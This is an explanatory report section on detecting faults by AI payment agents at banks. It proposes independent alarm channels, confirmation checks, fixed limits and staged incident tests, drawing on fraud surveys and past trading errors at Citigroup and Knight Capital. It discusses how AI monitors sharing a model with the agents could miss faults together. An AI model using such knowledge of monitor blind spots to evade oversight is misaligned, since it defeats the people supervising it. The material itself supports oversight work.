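Repeating a test can add little. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, counting a positive result on either test would have detected about 99% of cancers. Instead, the second test missed the same cancer as the first and raised false alarms for 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but running one monitor twice on the same log could easily have a similar result.

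The correlation between the two tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest. A bank should likewise measure both the correlation of misses on staged incidents and that of false alarms on quiet days, because neither can be inferred from the other.

### Checking before a drastic step

An official can act on either alarm at first and require confirmation later. HIV testing works similarly. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that clinics usually begin with a test that misses few infections, then confirm positive results with one that rarely gives false positives. The second test can be slower and more expensive because only people who test positive on the first one need it.

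In the payment example, the regulator could phone 300 randomly chosen landlords when either channel raises an alarm. If 1% of payments are going astray, the calls will find at least one case about 95% of the time. The two steps together detect 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94% of crises, compared with 81% if the regulator waits for both channels to raise an alarm. The callers would have to compare each answer with the bank's log, because a landlord may be missing rent that the tenant never sent. Any such check has to be quick and use different evidence from the alarm.

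### Channels that do not depend on language models

Banks had ways of noticing errors long before they had AI monitors. Fraud investigators have some of the best evidence on how these older channels compare. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips revealed 43% of them, more than any other method, and account reconciliation revealed 5%. But the frauds that reconciliation caught had typically lasted 8 months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by tips and 7 for those caught by automated transaction monitoring.

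The survey covers only detected frauds, so it can't show what share each method missed. Most of the culprits also tried to hide what they were doing, which a faulty payment agent may not do. If the agent fails to pay rent, the landlord will notice within days rather than months.

Reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same money, can catch errors that people reviewing a transaction miss. In April 2024 Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. A payments employee and an official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. According to Fortune (2025), a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment posted.

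Misdirected rents would not disturb the balances in this way, because the $1,200 that leaves the tenant's account would match the $1,200 that arrives in a stranger's. To detect this, the bank would need to compare the receiving account with an outside record, such as the lease or the landlord's own statement. This requires cooperation from landlords or their banks, and it usually happens after the money has moved. People can also tamper with the comparison, as fraudsters did in 7% of the ACFE cases by forcing or altering reconciliations.

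An ordinary program can enforce fixed limits before the money moves, by blocking a payment or raising an alarm when some number gets too high. A limit on value would not stop the rent payments, since each is of normal size. A limit on the number of payments to accounts new to the payer might stop them, but it would also block legitimate payments each September, when thousands of students pay new landlords.

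Banks' existing fraud controls may not fill this gap. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' warning that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. An agent has the customer's permission to make payments, so a payment it makes by mistake can look like one the customer chose to make.

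A customer hotline can pick up faults that nobody foresaw, but it needs staff, it works only after customers have lost money, and each bank hears only from its own customers. If an LLM answers the calls or sorts the messages, the hotline also has the weaknesses of an AI monitor. The bank can avoid this by giving callers a keypad option to report a missing payment and having an ordinary program count how many people choose it. It should offer the same option online, because fraud tips now arrive more often through web forms (46%) than by phone (23%).

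Employees supplied 55% of the tips in the ACFE survey, and customers 21%. Employees can notice oddities that no program measures, such as a colleague's unusual number of corrections. But they may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and a bank that automates its payments will have fewer people who see them. Protecting people who report and investigating their claims also costs money, and some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Organisations with a formal reporting channel typically found a fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, though the organisations with a channel may also have been better run in other ways.

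### Following the alarm to a person

Multiple warning channels do not help if nobody responds to them. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, describes how one safeguard after another failed. The software produced 711 warnings but displayed only 18 at a time, and the trader could override most of them without reading them all.

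Two teams were supposed to catch such errors as they happened. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about very large orders. The trader noticed the mistake after about 15 minutes and cancelled the order, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

Fixed limits worked better than people. They blocked $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, Britain's conduct regulator for financial firms. A limit on an order's total size would have stopped all of it. The firm's New York desk had such a limit, but the London desk did not.

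The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time but never tested how an order moved through all of them. A seeded test should therefore cover every step, through to a person's response.

Some warnings go only to people who aren't expecting them. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its trading software, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the markets opened, and that the firm had not acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so a test of its official alarms would not have covered them.

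Exercises can test senior officials too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two in which participants faced a staged loss of control over AI. The exercises exposed a gap in people's understanding of the consequences of such a loss.

### A design for the payment crisis

Each bank in the payment example could run six channels: the log monitor, the complaints monitor, a comparison of payments with leases, a limit on payments to new accounts, a hotline count and staff reports. If each channel independently raises a false alarm on 1% of days, the bank will have at least one on about 6% of days, or 21 days a year. It could respond to any alarm by phoning 300 landlords. At three minutes a call, this takes 15 hours of work, so ten people could finish in an hour and a half. Responding to false alarms would take about 315 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks for one employee.

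A regulator watching ten such banks would hear of at least one alarm on almost half of all days. It could respond only when at least three banks have an alarm on the same day, and leave the rest to the banks. If the false alarms are independent, they will trigger this rule about six times a year. A fault that affects all ten banks would trigger it about 95% of the time, even if each bank had only a 50% chance of noticing the fault.

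This high figure depends on the banks missing the fault independently. If they relied only on log monitors that share a model with the agents, all ten might miss it together. The lease comparison and the hotline don't share that weakness, but banks that buy the same reconciliation software would share its bugs. False alarms may also coincide, for example when students move in September, so the regulator would need to compare each day with the same time last year.

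The regulator would wait up to two hours for the landlord calls before asking the banks to pause their agents. If the calls had not settled the matter by then, it would treat the alarm as real. A pause might delay thousands of legitimate rent and wage payments, so the regulator should agree with the banks beforehand on how people can make urgent payments without the agents.

No bank can test the three-bank rule by itself. The regulator would have to stage the same incident at several banks on one day, using copies of their records, and check whether the alarms reached its staff in time. It could repeat the exercise every few months with a new kind of fault, and again whenever a vendor replaces a model that several banks use.

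Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators are questioning banks about AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors could also ask each bank how many staged incidents it ran last year and how many of them no channel detected.
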